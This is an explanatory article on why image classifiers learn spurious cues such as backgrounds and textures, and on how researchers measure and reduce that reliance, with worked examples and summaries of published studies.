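# Suppressing features that people would not use, to make image classifiers robust across domains

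## What misaligned features are and how they break classifiers in new domains

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "guitar". Developers collect labeled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the program's parameters until its output matches the labels. Anything in the pictures that correlates with the label can become part of the rule the classifier learns, including things a person would consider irrelevant, such as the background or surface texture. The classifier may then do very well on pictures like those in its training set but badly on pictures from elsewhere. Much of the research on robust image classification involves finding such cues and reducing models' dependence on them.

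The standard illustration is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained it on 20 photographs, hand-picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs, and its inputs came from an early layer of Inception, a neural network pretrained by Google. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom of the frame, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

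Ribeiro and his co-authors made this classifier bad on purpose, which retellings tend to omit, to see whether people would notice the fault. They showed 27 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning, ten of its predictions, eight of them correct. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned the snow or the background as a possible cue. After the students also saw an explanation of each prediction, three still trusted it and 25 named the snow. The case is good evidence that a classifier can rely on background alone and that a fair number of informed observers will miss this, but because the fault was deliberate, it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such classifiers.

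In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. According to *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024), the network had picked up on a metal token that technicians place on the patient, in a slightly different position at each hospital. The token identifies the hospital, and the hospital's pneumonia rate is enough for a reasonably good guess about the patient (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*). Accuracy was surprisingly low on scans from new hospitals.

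### Two rules that fit the same pictures

*Toward Learning Human-aligned Cross-domain Robust Models by Countering Misaligned Features* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses triangles and circles as a simple example of the problem. In the training data, all the triangles are one colour and all the circles another, so a classifier can label every training picture correctly by either shape or colour.

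Ordinary training has no means of choosing between them. The procedure, whose technical name is empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the parameters with the smallest average loss on the training examples:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training picture, $y_i$ its label, $n$ the number of pictures, and $f(x_i;\theta)$ the classifier's output under the parameters $\theta$. The loss $\ell$ measures how wrong an output is. In the simplest version it is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The shape rule and the colour rule both bring the average loss to zero, so both are perfect solutions of the problem as formulated, and training may arrive at either. They differ only on new pictures in which colour and shape no longer go together, where the shape rule still works and the colour rule fails.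 Wang, Huang and colleagues turn this into a bound on the error to expect.

Nothing in the pictures makes shape the right answer, though. Wang, Huang and colleagues concede that the choice is subjective and generally has nothing to do with the statistics of the problem. In *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023) likewise argue that, for a similar pair of rules, which one counts as useful depends on where the model will be used. The shape rule would be the wrong one for a machine that sorts plastic parts into bins by colour.

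### Source and target domains

A domain is a source of images with its own statistics. Photographs form one domain and pencil sketches another, and X-rays from two hospitals can differ enough to count as separate domains. A model is trained on one or more source domains and tested for robustness on a target domain.

*Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes domain adaptation from domain generalization by whether the developer has images from the target domain. In domain adaptation, the developer has some, with or without labels, and uses them to adjust the model to that domain. In domain generalization, the developer has none, so the model must work on a domain it has not seen in training. Li and colleagues consider this setting harder and more valuable, partly because very few target images may exist, as with paintings in a given style.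 Some papers use "domain adaptation" as the name for the whole field.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* that, without target images, the general problem has no solution unless one assumes something about how the training and test images relate. People handle such changes well, and unlike a classifier in ordinary training, they know what the label means. Methods that suppress features use this knowledge. Somebody decides in advance that colour, background or fine texture should not determine the label, and the method builds that decision into training. If the decision is wrong, the method will suppress the wrong features.

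### Spurious correlations, shortcuts and misaligned features

Wang, Ge and colleagues give an example that helps separate three terms the literature often uses interchangeably. Suppose a classifier must tell sea turtles from tortoises. A person looks at the shell, which is domed in a tortoise and flatter in a turtle, or at the feet. But people mostly photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so the background also predicts the label.

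The link between blue water and the label "sea turtle" is a spurious correlation. It exists in the collected photographs whether or not a model is trained on them, and it may not hold elsewhere. A shortcut is a decision rule that a model has learned and that relies on such a correlation. The water is a misaligned feature because it predicts the label in the source domain, but a person would not use it to identify the animal. The shell is a core feature because a person would use it.

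Whether a spurious correlation becomes a shortcut can depend on the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network, in which every unit of one layer connects to every unit of the next, to tell stars from moons in images where the object's position was enough to identify it. The network learned to classify by position. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have learned this shortcut from the same data because of its design.

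The word "spurious" has several meanings. To a statistician, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other, so that the link comes from chance or a third variable. Bell and Wang read 65 machine-learning papers on the subject in a first pass and found very few that used a causal definition. Researchers instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, did not generalize, was not what a human would use, or could do harm. A correlation can be spurious in one of these senses but not in another. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but the link is stable, and a model that predicted the tide from the light might do fairly well.

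Real classifiers can also rely on features that are stable across domains but that people do not use. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a model that clinicians trained on 84,743 photographs of the back of the eye to predict the patient's reported sex. The model kept most of its accuracy in a new domain, scoring 86.5% on images from the same collection and 78.6% on 252 images from a specialist eye hospital. Clinicians know of no distinct difference between male and female retinas, so every feature the model uses is misaligned by the definition above. Suppressing the features that ophthalmologists do not use would leave the model with no features to predict sex from.

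The cue in this example is only fairly stable. Accuracy in the new hospital was 85.4% for healthy eyes but 69.4% for eyes with disease at the fovea, the centre of the retina. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, trained their own models on a mixed population of patients and reached an AUC of 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The clinicians' model had reached 0.93 within its own collection. People may also learn to use the cue, since a feature may sometimes go unused only because nobody has noticed it yet. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020), a published letter, responds to a study by Yamashita and colleagues of signs that people could use to tell a patient's sex from these photographs.

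Human feature use is also a less clear-cut standard than the turtle example suggests. People recognize an object faster in its usual surroundings, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge, so background does play some part in human vision, although its absence impairs people much less than networks. And in medicine one may want a model that outperforms people, which makes agreement with them the wrong target.

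### Why a held-out test set misses the fault

People usually test a classifier by splitting the collected images at random, training on one part and measuring accuracy on the other. This is a good check for overfitting, where a model fits peculiarities of individual training images. Such a model classifies the training images correctly but makes mistakes on new images from the same source, which lowers its held-out accuracy.

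A network that relies on a shortcut passes the same check. In the star and moon images, the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A random split puts this pattern in both the training and test sets. The network did well on held-out images of this kind, but fell to random guessing when Geirhos and colleagues let the objects appear in other positions. They list at least three rules that would have classified the original images correctly: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test on images from the same source can distinguish these rules, because they all give the right answer there. The test images must differ systematically from the training set. For example, varying the size of the objects would expose a model that counted pixels.

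Overfitting and shortcut learning also need different remedies. More images from the same source reduce overfitting, because the peculiarities of single images average out. They do little against a shortcut, because the new images contain the same correlation. Geirhos and colleagues observe that even very large datasets contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

Choosing a model by its held-out accuracy can even mean choosing the one that does worse in a new domain. Ribeiro and his co-authors found this with a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into those about atheism and those about Christianity. It scored 94.0% on held-out posts, partly because it used message headers and authors' names, but 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects, where guessing would give 50%. When they removed many of these words by hand, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the held-out posts but rose to 69.0%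 on the web pages.

### Test sets that expose the fault

Researchers have therefore built test sets in which the familiar cues are missing or misleading. PACS, which Li and colleagues introduced, has 9,991 images of seven kinds of object (such as dogs, guitars and houses) in four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers usually train on three domains and test on the fourth, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes.

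ImageNet-Sketch does something similar on a larger scale. It has 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. Wang, Ge and colleagues found the sketches by searching the web, and added flipped and rotated copies for classes with too few good ones.

ImageNet-A consists of real, unaltered photographs. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019) downloaded large numbers of pictures for 200 ImageNet classes, removed those that ResNet-50, a widely used network, classified correctly, and chose 7,500 clear ones from the rest. They estimated human accuracy at about 90%, while DenseNet-121, a network not used in the selection, scored around 2%. Some of the errors plainly come from the background, as when a model associates snow with shovels. But the selection kept pictures that ResNet-50 misclassified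 for any reason, so a low score on ImageNet-A does not by itself show that a model uses misaligned features.

The Waterbirds dataset isolates the effect of the background. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new scenes, with 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land in the training set. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), three species labeled as waterbirds are really landbirds, so small differences between methods on the uncorrected version may not be meaningful.

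Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. Its average accuracy was 97.3% when they weighted the test images to match the mix in the training set, which is roughly what a random held-out sample would have shown. On the worst of the four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, accuracy was 60.0%. The network had labelled every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, which a rule based only on background would have got wrong. It therefore seems to have both learned a shortcut and overfitted, using the background to classify most of the birds and memorizing the exceptions in a way that did not carry over to new ones.

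## Why training favours shortcuts

Several rules can fit the training images perfectly, as shape and colour both did for the triangles and circles. Which one the classifier learns then depends on the parameters' starting values and how training changes them. Neural networks are nearly always trained by gradient descent, which computes how the loss would change with each parameter, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. These steps favour some features over others, and in a small enough case we can work out why by hand.

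### Two features that always agree

Suppose each training image boils down to two numbers, a core feature equal to $y$ and a misaligned feature equal to $3y$, where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. A logistic regression gives the features weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, adds them up into a score $s = w_1 y + 3 w_2 y$, and predicts the sign of the score. Training minimises the loss $\log(1 + e^{-ys})$. Because $y^2 = 1$, the quantity $ys$ is the same for every image:

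$$m = ys = w_1 + 3w_2$$

This is the margin. If it is positive the classifier is right, and the larger it is the more confident the classifier is. Each step of gradient descent, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the weights as follows:

$$(w_1, w_2) \;\leftarrow\; (w_1, w_2) + \frac{\eta}{1 + e^{m}}\,(1, 3)$$

The fraction shrinks as the margin grows, but the direction $(1,3)$ never changes, so weights that start at zero stay on the line $(c, 3c)$. With a learning rate of 0.2, the first step takes them to $(0.1, 0.3)$. The margin is now 1, of which the core feature supplies 0.1 and the misaligned feature 0.9. The second step is about half as long and points the same way, so the split stays at one to nine. The ratio is nine rather than three because a feature's size affects both how fast its weight grows and how much that weight adds to the margin.

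A new domain might reverse the misaligned feature. The image then becomes $(y, -3y)$ and the margin becomes $c - 9c = -8c$, which is negative for every positive $c$. The classifier mislabels all such images, and longer training only makes it more confident in its mistakes.

Weights of $(1, 0)$ would have classified the training images equally well and stayed correct after the reversal. Gradient descent doesn't reach them because the two features agree in every training image. Getting a margin of 1 from the core feature alone also takes a longer weight vector, with length 1 compared with about 0.32 for $(0.1, 0.3)$. If the misaligned feature were shrunk to $y/3$, it would supply only a tenth of the score, and the classifier would still be correct after the reversal.

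### A few images that break the pattern

Most real training sets contain some exceptions, such as a cow on a beach, but in practice a few exceptions do not stop classifiers from relying on the misaligned feature. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, find this puzzling. If even a small share of exceptions is added to the two-feature example, the max-margin classifier, which keeps the training images as far as possible from its decision boundary, gives the misaligned feature no weight. Gradient descent on such data converges to that classifier if it runs forever. They trace the failure to two kinds of skew in the data.

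What Nagarajan and colleagues call a statistical skew arises because training is slow to correct its early reliance on the misaligned feature. Suppose one image in ten is an exception. At the start every image has the same loss, so the first step counts all images equally and sets the weights of the core and misaligned features in the ratio of 1 to $3 \times (0.9 - 0.1) = 2.4$. Weights in that ratio misclassify every exception. The exceptions then have the largest losses, and their gradients start to push the misaligned feature's weight back down, but all the gradients shrink as training goes on. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the misaligned feature's contribution, relative to the core feature's, falls only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time. Halving it therefore requires squaring the training time. The decline is even slower when the correlation is stronger.

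They tested this on neural networks using two copies of a set of images, one with a cue that agreed with the label and one with the cue reversed, so that the cue predicted nothing across the two copies combined. Then they duplicated the first copy until it outnumbered the second ten to one. Duplicates do not change the max-margin classifier, yet networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the cue. This held for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

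A geometric skew does not go away with time. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that a linear classifier needs larger weights the more images it has to fit. A classifier that uses only core features must fit all the images that way, which takes large weights. It is cheaper to let the misaligned feature settle the majority and to add just enough weight on the core features to fit the few exceptions. The max-margin classifier is by definition the one with the smallest weights, so it takes the cheaper route. If $r$ is the size of the weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the images, the weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ on a misaligned feature of size 1 satisfies

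$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

With $r = 0.01$ the weight is at least 0.8, so reversing the feature takes at least 1.6 off a margin that may be only 1. The Waterbirds network described earlier looks much like this case, since it classified most birds by background and seems to have memorised the exceptions. As the correlation vanishes, $r$ approaches 1 and the upper bound forces the weight towards zero.

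The proofs cover linear classifiers on tasks that Nagarajan and colleagues deliberately made easy, where the core features determine the label perfectly and the cue takes only two values. The researchers also take the growth of the weights as an observed fact, without explaining it. Within those tasks, the two skews account for the whole failure. The researchers expect further causes for deep networks on harder tasks, and one of their experiments suggests that such causes exist. They tinted most pictures in a cats-and-dogs set blue and the rest green, with no link between tint and label, and a network still lost at least 20 points of accuracy when every test picture was green. They attribute the drop to a correlation that nobody would see, between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels.

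### Simple features crowd out complex ones

In all these examples, a straight boundary separates the classes by either feature. Features of real images differ in how complicated a boundary they need, and training favours those that need a simpler one, a tendency known as simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces in the simplest boundary that classifies as well as possible using that feature alone. One piece is enough if the positive examples lie on one side and the negative ones on the other. If the classes alternate in five bands, which the paper calls slabs, the boundary needs four pieces.

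One experiment used data with one simple feature and 49 complex, five-band features, each sufficient to predict the label perfectly. To see which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values between examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 complex features had no effect on the predictions and hardly any on the networks' confidence. The networks could still learn the complex features, and reached 100% accuracy with them when the simple one was removed. The results were the same with 249 complex features.

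Shah and colleagues found the same result with real images. They placed a handwritten 0 above every photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 above every photograph of a truck. Four standard networks, including ResNet-50, classified the images by the digit alone, although one of them scored 95.4% when given only the vehicles.

In the most surprising test, the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each complex feature predicted it perfectly. The networks still relied exclusively on the simple feature and reached a test accuracy of about 95%, although any of the complex features would have allowed 100%. No setting of the learning rate, batch size, momentum or weight decay in the search fixed this. Simplicity bias can therefore reduce accuracy even when the test images come from the source domain, which is hard to reconcile with the usual view that this bias makes networks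 generalise well.

It is less clear how much simplicity bias explains about photographs. Shah and colleagues prove the bias only for one small network on one constructed dataset. They label the wider claim, and the assumption that spurious features tend to be simple, as conjectures. In their dataset, one can count the pieces of a boundary between slabs, but in photographs it is hard to say how many pieces "texture" or "shape" needs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, argue that researchers rely on semi-synthetic data because there is no general definition of a feature. Their own rigorous account covers only networks with one hidden layer. The bias may also do harm when there is no obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that in such cases, even on balanced data, a model can perform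 worse on one group than another because that group's examples are more complex for the model.

### How one feature starves another

Simplicity bias does not explain how the preferred feature keeps a network from learning the others. Gradient starvation is a possible mechanism. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) coined the term for the way frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) developed it into a general account of training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and the one used in the worked example.

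In that example, each step contains the factor $1/(1 + e^m)$, which falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to less than 0.01 at a margin of 5, whichever feature raised the margin. Once a quickly learned feature has made the network confident about an image, that image contributes almost no gradient, so any slower feature in the same image stops growing.

Formally, let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data and $z_j^*$ the network's response to feature $j$ once training has finished. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

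$$\frac{\mathrm{d} z_j^*}{\mathrm{d}(s_i^2)} < 0$$

so that strengthening one feature weakens the response to the other. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that the stronger of two coupled features starves the weaker. The proof assumes two classes and a network so wide that it behaves like a linear function of its parameters. In a small demonstration without that assumption, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary between two clouds of points, using both coordinates. After a slight shift that made a straight boundary just possible, the network used one coordinate and ignored the other. Longer training didn't bring the second coordinate back, and neither did the usual remedies for overfitting.

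Pezeshki and colleagues' evidence from images comes from Colored MNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits in which colour agrees with the label for 80% or 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images, far below the 50% expected from guessing. But a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the shape of the digit can predict at most 75% of them. Colour is therefore the better predictor in the source domain, and a model needs no bias to prefer it. A more informative result is that test accuracy rose to 68.4% when they added a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming so confident. The network still learned colour, but it now learned shape well enough for shape to outweigh it. They chose the strength of the penalty with access to the test domain, so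 the figure shows that the network could learn shape, but not what accuracy a developer could expect in practice.

Starvation of the weaker features can help when the dominant feature also holds in the target domain, because ignoring the weaker ones protects against overfitting. A network may also have learned the core features to some degree even if it doesn't use them in its predictions. The section on changing the training data covers this question.

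### How predictive and how available a feature is

Colored MNIST mixes two reasons a model might rely on a cue, its predictivity and its availability. Katherine Hermann and three co-authors separate them in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, a 2024 conference paper. Predictivity is how well a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input, which depends on properties such as size and contrast. The two features in the worked example are equally predictive and differ only in availability. In the test where Shah and colleagues handicapped the simple feature, it was less predictive but more available, and the model still relied on it.

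Hermann and her co-authors generated data in which they could set each feature's predictivity and availability independently, then compared a model's reliance on each feature with what predictivity alone would justify. Linear models were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to bias the model towards the more available feature at the expense of the more predictive one.

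The linear model in the worked example does favour the larger feature, probably because the data are different. When no linear rule classifies every training image correctly, logistic regression has one best set of weights, and enlarging a feature shrinks its weight by the same factor. In the worked example, the two features are interchangeable and differ only in size. Backgrounds and objects in a photo collection fall somewhere between these cases, and nobody sets their availability by hand. It depends on the network as well as the images, so it is difficult to predict which cue a given model will prefer.

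### Predictive features that people cannot see

Image classifiers learn some features that people cannot see. An image's low spatial frequencies carry its smooth areas and broad outlines, and its high frequencies carry fine detail. In *High-Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Haohan Wang and colleagues separated the two in CIFAR-10 images. They found examples where a trained network misclassified the low-frequency version, which looks to a person much like the original, but correctly classified the high-frequency version, in which a person can see almost nothing. These examples were selected, so they show that a network can use such detail, but not how often it needs to. An earlier study by Jo and Bengio is also consistent with networks using such detail. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, they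 found that filtering the frequencies of the training images was enough to degrade test performance radically.

(Researchers also say that networks learn "low-frequency functions" first. That refers to how rapidly the output varies as the input changes, which is a version of simplicity bias, and it does not mean that networks prefer the smooth parts of a picture.)

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues went further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). An adversarial example is an image with a tiny alteration, usually imperceptible, that makes a network give the wrong label. They altered each training image so that a network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the images look mislabelled, such as a dog marked "cat". A new network trained only on these images still did far better than chance on ordinary test images with correct labels.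 The alterations must therefore contain patterns that are associated with the class in natural images.

These features are misaligned but need not be spurious: like the unknown signs of sex in the retina, they might hold up across domains.

### When in training a shortcut forms

Shortcuts may get ahead because networks learn them faster, and several studies from 2026 examine this timing directly. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, tracked a network on a two-class Colored MNIST. It learned colour almost at once, and the digit became dominant only later. Random noise in the images increased the network's reliance on colour, even though the noise carried no information about the label. Smaller batches (fewer images per gradient step) reduced that reliance. In their theory, too, gradient descent on the full dataset favours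 the shortcut and small random batches favour the core feature, but they assume that the network contains a separate part for each.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, assume no such division. In their data, the label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign (the core feature), so neither input alone predicts it. A third input is a shortcut that agrees with the label on all but a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples. Early in the training of a two-layer network, both features grow at the same exponential rate, but the shortcut starts out larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$ for data with $d$ inputs. It soon determines almost every prediction. For most of the remaining training, the network's confidence on the majority of examples keeps the core feature small, much as in gradient starvation. LaBonte and Muthukumar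 prove that accuracy on the examples where the shortcut disagrees with the label goes to zero, even with enough data for the network to have learned the core feature if there had been no shortcut.

The proof only works if exceptions become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. If their share is fixed, the shortcut's growth stalls once the network's confidence in it matches how often it is right, for example at 90% when one example in ten is an exception. The core feature can then catch up. In an idealised version with a single unit, its growth rate is about 0.40 with one exception in ten and 0.09 with one in a hundred. In simulations of the full network, several units learned the core feature around step 500. The shortcut shrank but never disappeared, and different units carried the two features. LaBonte and Muthukumar used large batches, 5,000 examples in the simulations, so their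 results do not really test the claim that small batches help.

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that no single layer was responsible for shortcuts in vision models. Earlier blocks of layers mostly contributed to encoding the shortcut, and later ones to losing the core feature.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, tested whether keeping the misaligned feature unreliable early in training would prevent shortcut learning. They laid artificial textures over CIFAR-10 photographs and varied how often the texture matched the class. They tested on images whose texture belonged to a different class from the object.

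| Early match between texture and class | Object named correctly, before biased training | After 1 epoch of it | After 48 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 30.5% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The early training clearly helped, but most of the benefit disappeared after one epoch (a single pass through the training images) of "biased training", a later stage in which texture again strongly predicted the class. Even the best figure is modest for a ten-class task, and it is an average over only two networks with three runs each.

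Park and colleagues also kept pretrained networks fixed and trained only a final classifier on top of them. Accuracy on the conflicting images fell from 56.9% to 44.9% as the match between texture and class rose from 10% to 75%, then dropped to 11.4% at a perfect match. The theory would lead us to expect this steep drop when the exceptions run out. Degrading the images while the texture still predicted the class perfectly lowered accuracy further, to 5.6%. Because the underlying networks never trained on the textures, these final classifiers show only how easily a shortcut forms on top of existing features. The study leaves open whether backgrounds and textures that occur naturally in photographs have the same effect as painted-on ones.

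## Tests of reliance on background, texture and other cues

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers planted a cue in the training data and checked whether a network learned it. Ordinary photo collections contain many cues that nobody chose, so researchers have to use a trained network's mistakes to infer which cues it relies on. They change one part of the picture, such as the background or the surface texture, and measure how the network's answers change. Changing one cue nearly always changes others as well, which causes much of the disagreement over these tests.

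### Animals at new camera locations

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) uses pictures from camera traps, which biologists leave in one place to photograph any animal that triggers them. The background at each location hardly changes between pictures, and no photographer chooses the scene. The dataset has 57,868 images of 15 kinds of animal from 20 locations in the American Southwest. Beery et al. trained Inception-v3, a network pretrained on ImageNet, on images from ten of the locations, then tested it on images taken on other days at those locations and on images from nine new ones.

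| Input | Error at training locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The two test sets had a similar mix of species, so that probably doesn't explain the gap.

In the second row of the table, cropping the images to the animal halved the errors, but the network still made more than twice as many at new locations as at familiar ones. If the background were the whole problem, cropping should have closed most of this gap. However, a box drawn around an animal still contains some ground and vegetation, and locations also differ in lighting, viewing angle and type of camera. The study clearly shows that the network did badly in new domains, but not how much of this was due to the background, although people often cite it as evidence that networks rely on backgrounds.

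Using all the training images from each location instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy on cropped animals at the new locations only from 80.6% to 83.4%. Researchers still use the dataset for this purpose. *WildIng* (2026) tests a wildlife model on it and on camera-trap pictures from the African savanna.

### Swapping the background

To isolate the effect of the background, *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted each one onto the background of another photograph. It grouped the photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle. In one version of the test set, the new background came from an image of the same class, so a bird might move from one branch to another. In another version, it came from a class chosen at random.

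The difference in accuracy between these two versions measures how much a network depends on a suitable background. Both versions have rough edges from cutting and pasting, which may cause errors by themselves. Comparing pasted images with the original photographs, which lack those edges, would therefore have been misleading.

Networks trained on the nine classes lost 13 to 22 percentage points of accuracy when the background came from a random class. Networks pretrained on the full ImageNet lost 6 to 14 points. The researchers could not explain why the pretrained networks did better. Training on finer classes reduced the drop in accuracy by only 2.3 points, and training on more images of the same classes made almost no difference.

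They also trained networks on pictures with the object removed. These networks classified ordinary photographs correctly 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The background is therefore a fairly predictive cue in ImageNet, and networks can gain accuracy in ordinary training by using it. For about 35% of the test images, a normally trained network classified the original photograph correctly but got it wrong once the object was placed on a random background.

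The study's most quoted figure, 87.5%, is a worst case. It is the share of objects for which the researchers could find at least one background, out of a large number, that made a network name the background's class instead of the object's. The single most misleading insect background did this for 52% of the objects that were not insects.

Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at classifying from the background alone, but they lost less accuracy when the background did not match the object. More accurate networks seem to get better at using both the object and the background, but to improve faster at using the object. Xiao and colleagues did not test people on these images. They infer that people depend less on the background than networks do, since most of the objects are easy to recognise.

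### Backgrounds that fit more or less well

A random background might be slightly odd or completely absurd. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) used a scale of how odd the background is instead of an all-or-nothing comparison. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled in the holes, and pasted in objects from 918 classes.

To say how far an object is from a background, they used the classifiers' own view of which classes are alike. The last layer of a classifier holds a list of weights $u_i$ for each class $i$, and classes that the network treats as similar have weights that point in similar directions. The distance between classes $i$ and $j$ is

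$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i \rVert \, \lVert u_j \rVert}$$

which is 0 when the two lists point the same way. The researchers rescaled this distance and averaged it over ten networks. For each background, they then ranked all the classes by their distance from the object that had originally been there.

Accuracy fell steadily from the best-fitting objects to the worst-fitting in all 35 models tested, by about 9 to 19 points. The models included CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions rather than to choose from a list of classes, so learning from language did not remove the dependence on background.

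The trend is an average across backgrounds. Natural scenes produced most of the decline, and in front of some man-made scenes the networks did better with less related objects. The trend also depends on the scale used to measure distance. The decline reappeared when the researchers derived the distances from networks trained without labels, with a simple classifier added on top. But distances from a dictionary-like hierarchy of words, or from CLIP's representation of the class names, gave differently shaped curves. The scale therefore measures similarity as image classifiers learn it, and nobody has compared it with people's judgments of similarity.

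Bersch and colleagues also looked inside a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and passes information between them. In some of its errors, many patches indicated the correct object but the final answer was still wrong. A rule that sometimes swapped the network's first and second choices corrected 4,277 of these errors and made 456 correct answers wrong. Overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points, but the researchers measured this on the same images they had used to set the rule. In most of the extra errors on ill-fitting backgrounds, however, few patches indicated the correct object.

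Qizhou Wang and colleagues built the CounterAnimal test set in 2024 to find backgrounds that mislead CLIP in particular. It groups real photographs of each animal by background, such as polar bears on snow and polar bears on grass. CLIP models did much worse on the less common backgrounds, while networks trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy. But the researchers chose backgrounds where a CLIP model's accuracy dropped, which biases the comparison against CLIP, much as ImageNet-A is biased against ResNet-50.

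### Cat shapes with elephant skin

Texture is harder to separate from an object than the background is, because it covers the object. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first tried removing texture from the images. Networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and on line drawings of edges. But the networks had never trained on such images, so their errors may have come from the unfamiliar format rather than from a reliance on texture.

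The researchers therefore made pictures whose shape and texture matched different classes. They used style transfer, which adjusts the pixels of a new image step by step until its layout matches one image (the content image) and its texture matches another (the style image), as measured by the responses inside a trained network. For example, using a photograph of a cat for content and a close-up of elephant skin for style produces a picture of a cat covered in elephant skin.

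They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images across 16 everyday categories, using only source pictures that all four networks had classified correctly. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, then a burst of visual noise, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The participants were given neutral instructions and told that there was no right answer.

Shape bias is the share of shape decisions among all decisions that match either cue:

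$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape decisions}}{\text{shape decisions} + \text{texture decisions}}$$

People chose the shape in 95.9% of these decisions. The rate was 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet, all convolutional networks trained on ImageNet.

The formula leaves out answers that match neither cue, and there can be many. In a later test on similar images, a ResNet-50's answer matched the shape on 11.7% of images, the texture on 48.4% and neither on about 40%. Its shape bias was $11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4) = 19.5\%$. Geirhos and colleagues note that many of the images were also hard for people to recognise.

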